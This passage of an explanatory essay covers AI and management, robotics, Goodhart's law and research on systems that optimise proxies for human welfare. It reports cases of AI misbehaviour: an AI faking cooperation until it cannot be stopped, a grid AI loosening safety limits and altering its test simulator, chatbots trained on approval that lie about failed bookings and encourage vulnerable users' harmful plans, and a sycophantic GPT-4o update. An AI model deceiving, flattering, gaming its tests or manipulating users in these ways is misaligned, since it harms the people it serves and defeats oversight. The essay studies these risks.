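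The timing also makes it hard to blame AI for much of what has happened. Gallup's average was rising long before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Quartz reports that postings for middle-management jobs fell by about 42 per cent between their peak in April 2022 and late 2025, but the peak came before ChatGPT, and hiring in general cooled afterwards. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no change after 2022 in the trend of senior employment at firms that adopted AI, although their senior group includes many people who manage nobody. Their result for juniors suggests that AI may even make teams smaller at first. If a firm lets its number of juniors fall by 9 per cent, a manager who had ten will have about nine, even if the hierarchy stays the same. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which teams also shrink at first and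 grow only when the technology is more advanced.

The loss of a manager does not prove that software has taken over the manager's role. If an engineer at Meta shares a manager with 49 colleagues, software may supervise the engineer more closely than before, or the engineer may have more freedom, and the number of people per manager is the same in both cases.

Managers also do work that instructions don't replace. Gallup found that about seven in ten employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged in their jobs, whatever the size of their team, compared with one in four of the rest. Engaged employees may be more likely to call feedback meaningful, so the gap probably overstates the effect of the feedback. Harter says that a conversation of 15 to 30 minutes is enough. Half an hour a week with each employee would take a manager six hours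 for a team of 12 and 25 hours for a team of 50.

*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), another theoretical paper, treats work of this kind as a limit on how many people a manager can handle with AI. Suppose each team member takes four hours of a manager's 40-hour week, three for routine coordination and one for decisions that need a human. The manager can handle ten people. If AI does all the coordination, the manager can handle 40, but never more, however cheap AI becomes. In general, the limit is 1/f, where f is the share of the manager's time that each team member still needs. The paper assumes this minimum share and doesn't measure it, so it can't show whether 50 people per manager is too many at Meta.

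A company can cut human management too far, even when its employees value it. Lichtenberg reports that managers drop coaching and mentoring first when their teams double, and the damage may take years to appear in the accounts. In a later Korn Ferry survey, summarised in InternetUA's *Компанії масово скорочують керівників через ШІ* (2026), 39 per cent of employees said that a lack of managers had left them disoriented.

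### How long would AI need human hands?

An AI agent with a budget and a goal in the physical world needs people for physical tasks such as unpacking boxes, which is why Andon Labs' agent Luna hired shop staff. Hiring is also cheaper at first, since a person will do an errand for the price of an hour's work, while Davidson and Hadshar put the cost of a humanoid robot at roughly $30,000 to $150,000. But an agent can hire people without directing their every movement. If it wants a wall painted, it can agree a price with a painter and leave the painter to it, as most human customers do. Close direction becomes attractive only if it makes the work cheaper or better, so the doubts about monitoring apply here too.

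Robots could make the whole stage short. By Davidson and Hadshar's count, manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total by May 2025, and the number of robots of all kinds had most recently taken six years to double. They think the number could double in about a year once AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. Growing from 100,000 to 100 million requires ten doublings, which would take about ten years at the faster pace and sixty at the slower one. Even 100 million would be few compared with the world's manual workers. They also cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had recently been falling by 40 per cent a year, rather than the 15 to 20 per cent the bank had forecast.

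Some workplaces may skip the stage in which AI directs people. A warehouse that handles standard boxes could go straight from ordinary pickers to robots that look nothing like people. Repairing old houses is harder to automate this way, because every house is different and a robot would have to cope with all of them. AI direction could also delay the switch to robots. If it makes a human worker 1.5 times as productive for the same wage, a robot has to do 1.5 times as much work per dollar as before to compete.

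While this stage lasts, the economy is short of manual labour, which should help manual workers. Davidson and Hadshar think manual wages might rise, but they are less sure if many former office workers are looking for the same jobs. They add that detailed instructions could make workers easier to substitute for one another. If a headset supplies a builder's skill, the employer can replace that builder with anyone willing to wear it. A large pay rise for the builder also gives the employer another reason to buy a robot.

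## What goes wrong when human welfare is the number to be raised?

An optimiser can pursue human welfare only through a proxy, such as survey answers, days without illness or approving clicks on a chatbot's replies, and it can raise any of these without making anyone's life better. So if software harms people because its objective is the wage bill or the number of parcels, the obvious remedy of making welfare the objective may not help them.

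### Goodhart's law

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives the usual wording of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law describes a tendency whose strength depends on how hard someone tries to raise the measure.

Suppose a city scores 1,000 schemes for making its residents happier by surveying the people who try them. The true benefits are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the survey usually measures them correctly. But ten schemes of average benefit score 50 points too high, perhaps because they make people afraid to complain. If the city picks at random from the hundred highest scores, it will usually get one of the best schemes, and the average benefit is about 9. If it picks from the top ten, it will always get one of the schemes with inflated scores, and the average benefit is 5, no better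 than choosing from all 1,000 at random. The survey is equally accurate in both cases, so the worse result comes from selecting more strictly.

The outcome of maximising a measure depends on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme benefits. *Take Goodhart Seriously* finds that harder optimisation keeps helping when very large benefits are more common, but becomes useless and then harmful as very large errors become more common. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out similar cases formally, including one in which the true goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises. A measure's good record in ordinary use therefore can't show that it is safe to maximise. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that these mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful.

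### Eight hours, two tasks

An accurate measure can also fail, because effort put into what it counts can't go to anything else. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even where they could measure and reward output. They pointed to the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

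A warehouse picker has the same problem. Suppose the picker divides eight hours between speed, which the scanner measures, and care, which nobody measures. If s hours go to speed and c to care, the day's work is worth √s + √c, so the first hour spent on either is worth more than the last.

| Hours on speed | Hours on care | Value of the day's work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.86 |
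| 7 | 1 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 2.83 |

An employer who rewards only speed gets the result in the last row. Moving the first two hours from care to speed lowers the value by just 0.14, but moving the last hour lowers it by 0.82. A mild incentive might therefore do little damage, while a strong one loses nearly a third of the value. The employer would do better to pay a flat wage, as long as the picker will do a day's work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general result is that the harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be. They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person, who can earn a bonus, and the rest to another, who gets a fixed wage.

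Neither remedy transfers easily to a machine that is supposed to raise welfare. A picker on a flat wage is still guided by habits, pride and some idea of what the customer wants, but an optimiser in the strict sense has only its objective, so weakening the reward leaves nothing else to guide it. A warehouse can separate picking from packing, but it is hard to see how one system could look after a person's income while another looked after the friendships that the extra working hours displace.

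### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned this intuition into a theorem. In its model, a human values several features of the world, and welfare rises with each. Resources are limited, so raising one feature can mean lowering another. The human gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the features, and the robot keeps raising the proxy as far as resources allow.

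One example is a social media feed whose designer values advertising revenue, the quality of users' interactions, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True welfare is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. The designer can measure only the first two, so the proxy includes only those. Suppose the feed starts with little advertising and high well-being, and that none of the four values can fall below zero.

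| | Revenue | Interactions | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later still | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Raising the proxy from 2 to 10 increases welfare from 16 to 20, the highest possible level. Raising it further to 14 loses the whole gain, and the last 0.14 points leave people worse off than when they started. A designer who watched only the proxy would see improvement throughout.

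Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, everything the proxy omits will have fallen to its lowest possible level. They also prove that, under two conditions, raising any incomplete proxy far enough will push welfare below any given level, whichever features the designer chose and whatever method the robot uses. First, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, which broadly means that gaining more of one thing eventually stops making up for losing another. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough.

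When the theorem's conditions don't hold, a crude proxy may do little harm. If a rule stopped diversity and well-being from falling below 4, the same robot would finish with a total of 19.7, almost the best possible. If an hour spent on speed were always worth as much as an hour spent on care, the picker's employer could reward speed alone and lose nothing. Improving one feature may also improve another. A programme that aims only to reduce deaths from dirty water, for example, will probably improve school attendance too. The theorem therefore doesn't justify opposing every numerical target in public health, but it does give good reason to worry once further gains have to come at the expense of something nobody is measuring.

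The paper offers two remedies. One is to build a robot that leaves the omitted features unchanged, though its designer would have to protect features that nobody may have listed. The other is for the human to keep revising the proxy. In the example, the robot should first raise revenue and interactions, because they are the scarcest, and the human should intervene when all four features reach 5. This works in the model if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the human to react. But the human in the model can see all four numbers, while the designer of a real feed left out well-being because it was hard to measure.

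### Making people smile

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagines an extreme version of the problem. A programmer tries to keep a very powerful AI safe by giving it a worthwhile final goal, such as human happiness. A commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes his examples. An AI told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins, which is more efficient than telling jokes. When the programmer forbids interference with the muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If told to make people happy, it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

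Bostrom accepts that such a clever machine might know this was not what anyone meant. But its goal would still be to make people happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind, so the knowledge would mainly help it pretend to cooperate until nobody could stop it.

*Superintelligence 12*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, points out that his cases involve an unprecedentedly competent agent and give people no second try. If an ordinary robot began paralysing faces, it would cause a scandal and people would switch it off. The cases also assume that the AI pursues its stated goal literally, and IEET notes that critics think AI need not work that way. Present-day language models have learned a lot about what people mean from human writing, and one asked to make somebody smile will usually try a joke. But a model trained to raise a score may still find unwelcome ways to do so,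 even if it understands what people mean.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider it hopeless to forbid bad methods one at a time, as the programmer does with the facial muscles, when a sufficiently capable AI has a fixed objective based on outcomes. They imagine an AI that runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator that runs the tests. A designer could rule out both tricks but could not list all the others. Under the paper's assumptions, a safe objective would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

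The main theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, but people's values are far more orderly. Anyone who learns that paralysed faces are unacceptable can guess that electrodes are too. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups, with perfect inference inside each group and none between groups, and argue that the burden probably remains enormous. The relaxed assumption is still pessimistic about how much an AI could infer from examples.

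They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, even a few bits of information about what people want are enough for a beneficial proxy to exist, provided that something keeps the AI close to its starting behaviour. The city choosing from its hundred best schemes was in this position. The theorem guarantees that a suitable amount of pressure exists, but it doesn't specify where the city should stop.

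### Facebook's meaningful interactions

In January 2018 Facebook changed how its News Feed ranked posts and gave users' well-being as a reason. Nieman Lab (2018) reported that the company would favour posts from friends, family and groups over those from businesses and the media. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018), the head of News Feed described the aim as "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passive viewing was worse for people than interacting, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

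Three years later, Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, described internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* had obtained about the change. To measure "meaningful social interactions", Facebook gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five points, and a significant comment or a reshare with text thirty. It then multiplied the points according to how the people knew each other.

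Suppose a photograph of a new baby gets 100 likes and five significant comments, and a political insult gets ten likes and twenty significant comments from people arguing. Before the multipliers, the photograph scores 250 points and the insult 610. Comments may well have been a fair sign of meaningful conversation while nobody was trying to provoke them, but once Facebook rewarded them, publishers and politicians had a reason to start arguments.

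Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One of the company's successes was a post listing things that almost all white people were supposedly guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them criticising it or arguing about race. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Facebook's data scientists wrote that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Many of the users they surveyed in summer 2018 thought their feeds had got worse.

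The change had benefits too. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The harm to politics is harder to establish. The parties were reporting on their own behaviour, BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, and no experiment compared countries with and without the new ranking. A Facebook spokesman said the company had not caused the world's divisions, many of which were older than social media. That is true, but the narrower complaint was that the ranking rewarded anger.

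Well-being was only one reason for the change. Comments and other interactions had been declining through 2017, and the documents show that Facebook feared people might eventually leave. Its staff found that rewarding posts likely to be reshared in long chains helped false content spread, and in 2020 the company removed that reward for civic and health topics. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interactions metric. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy depends on a human who notices the damage and revises the proxy, but Facebook, whose staff did notice, also wanted a high interactions count for its own sake.

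### Can a better feed make people happier?

In the most ambitious test so far, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 American election. They randomly assigned each person to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. For example, one moved up posts that showed compassion or reasoning, and another added news from credible sources.

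On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-degree scale, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. This small change would reverse two and a half years of the recent widening in America. Well-being did not change, and people reported slightly more negative experiences on social media. They also spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit and a little more on X.

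The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. A change by the platforms themselves might have a larger effect. Hiding posts from users in the study also could not lead publishers to behave differently, whereas changes in publishers' behaviour were the main problem with Facebook's metric. Still, a feed that is better for democracy evidently need not make people happier, and someone has to decide how much of one benefit to give up for the other.

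Another approach is to let users decide. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes people who re-ranked their own feeds by the values they wanted to see more of. The resulting order did not correlate with the platform's engagement-based order, so engagement is a poor guide to the values people choose when asked. Those choices could also be a poor guide, since many people sincerely ask for documentaries and then watch something else.

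### Letting people vote on the rule

If experts can't agree on what welfare is, an optimiser could aim for whatever people vote for. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried this with a game about sharing money.

In every round, four players each receive some coins and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent and is then divided between them according to a rule. Suppose one player gets ten coins and the others two each, and all of them contribute everything. The 16 coins become 25.6. An equal split gives each player 6.4, so the rich player would have done better to keep the ten. Payment in proportion to contributions gives the rich player 16 and the others only 3.2 each. A third rule, which the researchers call liberal egalitarian, pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute.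 In this example it also gives everyone 6.4, but it pays nothing to anyone who keeps all their coins.

The researchers first recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. An AI then searched for the rule that won the most votes from these virtual players. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play again for real money. The researchers used the new data to improve the virtual players and repeated the process. The three main experiments involved 4,776 people.

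| Rival to the AI's rule | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 66.2% |
| In proportion to contributions | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule by an AI trained on purely self-interested players | 57.2% |
| Decisions by trained human referees | 63.3% |

The human referees had about an hour of training and earned £2 for each vote. The AI's rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It did less well where the starting coins were most unequal, winning 47.4 per cent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, a margin too small to show which rule voters preferred.

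The AI trained on self-interested players produced a rule that favoured the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. But the rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone lost, including the majority. This suggests that a vote can protect a minority only when that minority has something to withhold. A rule that paid nothing to a fourth player with no coins might win 75 per cent of the vote if the other three did better under it.

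Votes are therefore a proxy for welfare as well, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority". They suggest adding protection for minorities to the objective, as constitutions do in law. Somebody would then have to choose the protections, and the vote was supposed to spare the researchers that kind of decision. The AI's rule would also look harsher outside the game, where people could lose a share because they were ill. In the game, every player could afford to contribute half their coins. Koster and colleagues want AI to design policies that people and their representatives would decide whether to adopt, so they are not proposing a governing machine like Dubarle's.

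### Training assistants for the long run

Chatbot developers already ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that this treats satisfaction in the moment as a proxy for long-term well-being. They divide well-being into thinking skills, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency, and collect evidence that an assistant can help with each in the short term but damage it over time. In one study they cite, cancer specialists who used AI for a year became more productive at first but gradually lost some of their expertise. But there is also evidence that people who already have a moderate circle of friends can become less lonely with an AI companion.

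Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, and most people would prefer it to a discouraging one. After weeks of hearing it, the person may have put off facing the truth. Because the raters compare single replies, the training doesn't account for this harm. The paper also cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their well-being did not improve.

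They want developers to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term well-being. The cheapest way to train it would be to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user see another person's point of view. A second way would use a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most expensive would compare whole conversations by their results, asking users days or weeks later about regret or progress towards their goals. They answer the charge of paternalism by letting users choose the mode and overrule its advice, though they admit that defaults and labels can still steer people.

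The cheaper methods are the most exposed to Goodhart's law. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), for example, uses a rubric that gives a reply 0.25 points for being concise and 3 for referring to any principle of the relevant part of human flourishing. The rubric is meant for comparing models, but if a developer trained a model on it, the model would be rewarded twelve times as much for mentioning such a principle as for being concise.

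Asking people about an assistant's advice a month later makes it harder for the assistant to score well with empty phrases, because bad advice has had time to fail. But follow-up requires more personal data, and people whose lives have gone badly may not reply. Even if people answer honestly, an assistant trained to reduce regret could succeed by making them less inclined to question their decisions rather than by helping them make better ones.

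## Would a system rewarded for satisfying people change them?

An AI assistant meant to keep a dieter satisfied can either help with the diet or make the dieter worry less about eating badly. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training, soothing people's worries about their health worked better than reminding them to eat well. When Alice later asks for fast food, the assistant orders it. She eventually becomes truly content, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the original request.

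Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the paper, had argued more generally in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system rewarded for satisfying people can raise its score by making them easier to satisfy. His main example was social media. An algorithm rewarded for clicks does well by showing people what they like, but it can do even better by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. Dubarle had reached a similar conclusion about governments, and Zuboff about advertisers. In Russell's version, nobody has to intend the result, because a search for higher scores can find it by trial and error.

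A preference shift is a change in what a person wants, caused by the system that serves them. An objective contains an influence incentive if a system can score higher by changing the person. Russell's worry combines three claims that need different evidence: common objectives contain such an incentive, real systems act on it, and people stay changed afterwards. Arithmetic is enough to establish the first claim. The third requires studying people, and few experiments have followed them long enough to test it.

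### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Engineers usually assume a person has one fixed set of wishes, which they represent as a table of what each action is worth. Carroll and colleagues use several tables, one for each state of mind the person might be in. A state of mind includes anything that affects how the person rates an action, such as tastes, beliefs and mood. At each step, the system acts, the person rates the action by the table for their current state, and the action may move them to another state with a different table.

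In their main example, Bob has two possible states of mind. At each step, an AI either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. In his ordinary state, he rates being shown them at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his ordinary state. Doing nothing is assumed to be worth 0.

Let aₜ be the AI's action at step t, θₜ Bob's state of mind at that step, and R(a, θ) the rating that a Bob in state θ gives to action a. Over H steps, the AI's total score is

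R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + … + R(a_H, θ_H).

| Number of steps | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 |

The first showing loses 100 points and each later one earns 100, so always showing scores 100 × (H − 2) over H steps. If there are more than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob immediately and keep him converted. This would still be true if the ordinary Bob gave the AI 10 points for every step in which it left him alone. Over three steps, leaving him alone would earn 30 points, compared with 100 for always showing.

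Carroll and colleagues think this objective resembles that of recommender systems that learn over many steps, because those systems usually count clicks or viewing time as they occur. The resemblance is rough, since a click isn't a rating from −100 to 100.

The total of Bob's satisfaction ratings doesn't show whether converting him was good for him. A defender of the objective could say that Bob is better off because, if the ratings are right, he has gained 800 units of satisfaction. But adding the ratings assumes that the ordinary Bob and the converted Bob measure satisfaction on the same scale. The ordinary Bob could protect himself by rating the first showing at −1,000, and the converted Bob could respond by raising his own ratings, without either set of ratings becoming more accurate. Anyone who objects to the conversion also needs a reason beyond the arithmetic.

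### Whose wishes should count?

Judging every step by the wishes Bob started with would fix this only if the AI learned those wishes before he became a conspiracy theorist. Ten showings would then score −1,000, and the AI would leave him alone. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he somehow drifted back to his ordinary self, it would convert him again against his current wishes. Asking him again every month might not help, because by then the AI would have kept him wanting the same thing.

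Scoring an AI by a person's original wishes can also reward it for changing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but will hate it if he becomes one. Judged by his original wishes, the best policy is to encourage him into poetry and keep him there, although he then rates every step at −10. The AI's actions cause his change of mind, but the kept score still uses his original wishes.

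Judging everything by the person's final wishes is worse for Bob. A single showing is enough, because it changes him into someone who gives it +100 in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a reply after reading it. Readers may rate a reply highly when it flatters them or hides a mistake, even if they wouldn't have done so had they been properly informed.

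They compared eight rules in all. The table gives the best policy under each rule in Bob's case, in Derek's, and in a third case where clickbait attracts more attention today but leaves readers disillusioned. Bob starts as his ordinary self.

| Whose wishes count | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Uses it only at the last step |
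| The person's at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet | Avoids it |
| The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Uses it |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Uses it |
| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Avoids it |
| The person's at each moment, planning only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Uses it |
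| Those of one state of mind chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Those of every possible state, none of which may prefer having no AI | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Avoids it |

Two of the rules avoid harm in all three cases, but only by making the AI extremely cautious. It does nothing for Bob or Derek, and gives the readers ordinary news. A fourth example shows the drawback of this caution. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but she is glad of it once she is up and energised. Under both cautious rules, the trainer doesn't nudge her.

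Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues gave the two cases the same mathematical structure, so a rule based only on that structure must treat them the same way. Somebody has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Forbidding all influence would rule out tutors and therapists, whom people pay to change them. The examples are tiny, and each shows only that a rule can fail, not how often it would, but they are enough to refute the idea that an AI becomes safe as soon as it aims at what people "really" want.

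The model also defines a change in a person very broadly. Someone who wants breakfast at eight but no longer wants it at nine counts as having moved to a new state of mind, and so does someone who has learned a new fact. Carroll and colleagues concede that it seems strange to call either of these a change in what the person values. This breadth means the model covers more than preference shift in the ordinary sense, and some of the experiments below are about deception or bad moods instead.

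### How far ahead the system plans

A system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to convert the ordinary Bob, because it doesn't count the later ratings that would make up for the immediate loss. This doesn't show that short-sighted systems are safe.

A video app might get 50 minutes a day from someone with varied tastes and 60 once they were hooked on a single kind of video. If hooking them meant losing 200 minutes of viewing at the start, while the app showed them things they didn't yet like, the extra 10 minutes a day would make up the loss after 20 days. The app would therefore try to hook them if it planned a year ahead, but not if it planned only a week ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases, in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after entering the second. If the system can get more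 reward on average after the change than it ever could without it, a long enough planning horizon always makes the change worthwhile.

Planning further ahead can discourage a system from using clickbait. Suppose a misleading headline gains an app five minutes of use today but loses it a minute on every later day, because the reader trusts the app less. After five days the gain is gone. A system that optimises only for today will use the headline, and one that plans a month ahead will avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But an app that lengthened its horizon to reduce clickbait might also learn how to get people hooked.

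Some kinds of influence also take several steps, so a system trained on short episodes never practises them. This offers some protection against slow persuasion, but none against a reply that changes the reader's opinion before the reader rates it.

### Steering people in simple games

A system rewarded for influencing people might still be unable to do it. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used three games to test whether a machine could influence people's choices. Training a system directly on people would have taken far too many rounds, so they first trained a neural network to imitate how people had played. A second network, the adversary, was trained against the imitation until it could steer its choices, and then played against new volunteers.

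In one game, volunteers repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice paid. The adversary decided in advance which squares would pay on each turn and tried to make people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it could not make the target pay more often. The 157 volunteers still chose the target 70 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent one might expect from equal rewards.

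The adversary did this by timing the rewards. It put a run of early rewards on the target, and once a player had settled on the target, it put rewards on the other square, where the player wouldn't see them. Players who tried the other square without success tended to go back to the target on the next turn, so the adversary put a reward on the other square for that turn.

In the second game, people had to press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one. An adversary with no information about the individual player raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 turns by reordering the shapes.

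The third was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a volunteer received 20 units and could invest some of them with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary chose how much to repay. One version, trained to earn as much as possible, began with generous repayments to win people's trust, then cut them sharply, and repaid nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, encouraged people to invest more so that there was enough to share. It ended with a smaller gap in earnings than the first version or one that repaid at random. The same method can therefore cheat people or help them cooperate, depending on the objective.

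Success depended on a good model of the person. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm reached only 58 per cent when Dezfouli and colleagues tried it on their imitation of human players. This makes Zuboff's companies, with years of data on each customer, more worrying than a stranger with a clever program. But the researchers had told their system to steer people, so the games show that machines can steer people, not that a system will start doing so by itself. The adversary also didn't need to change what the volunteers wanted. They wanted smiling faces throughout, and it misled them about where to find the faces.

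### The two users in a hundred

Training a chatbot to win users' approval can be enough to teach it to manipulate them, at least when the users are simulated. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played users who talked with it and gave its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model to produce more replies like those the users had liked, then repeated the process with the new model.

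Within a few rounds, the model learned to deceive. When a booking tool failed, it told the user that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip by asking about the weather in New York. It also encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, if they approved of encouragement. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after this kind of training.

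Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot can learn to give bad advice even if few users reward it. In one version of their simulated therapy conversations, only 2 per cent of users did so. The background given for these users described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the others were described as independent. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable users' harmful plans and to give everyone else sensible answers. It did this even when the vulnerable users were not called gullible, so it could identify them from other clues.

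A chatbot trained for approval can learn to treat even a very small minority differently. Suppose two out of 100 users like harmful encouragement and the other 98 dislike it. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice pleases 98 of them, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement pleases two. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart pleases all 100. Training for approval pushes towards this, even though it adds only two thumbs-up.

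A company would have trouble noticing this behaviour. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored about the same as before its training. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the model switched from the lie to the subtler attempt to put the user off. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. That reasoning, like Luna's explanation of its own leniency, is weak evidence about what produced the advice.

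Most of these results concern systems that exploit people without changing what they want. The simulated drug user already wanted drugs and a chatbot that approved. Russell's mechanism appears more clearly in another setting, where users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking. If they went ahead, they enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead, so it raised its later ratings by changing what people did.

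Williams and colleagues admit that this setting was unrealistic, because all the users were simulated and their instructions made them reward the harm. The researchers had good ethical reasons not to try it on real people. They also tried planning horizons of up to ten steps, but found little more harm than with one or two because the training became unstable. The danger of long planning therefore remains mostly theoretical for chatbots like these, though a better training method could change that.

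### An update that users liked

OpenAI came close to running a real-world version of the experiment by accident. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

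Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Before the launch, the model did well in most automated tests, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for flattery in its launch process, and it gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts. Willison (2025), in *30th April 2025*, quotes its first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

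This is good evidence that a model can become worse for people while scoring well on their approval, and that a large company can miss it. It is less certain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI called its account an early assessment and blamed a combination of changes, including how the model used its memory of the user. The episode is also little evidence of preference shift, since most people already like being agreed with and a flattering chatbot can win their approval without changing them. It is some comfort that the full update lasted only a few days, partly because so many people noticed it, but a model that flattered only two users in a hundred would have drawn much less attention.

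### What people ask of Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with it from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment. It overlaps with preference shift but is not the same, since a person can act on a false belief without any change in what they want.

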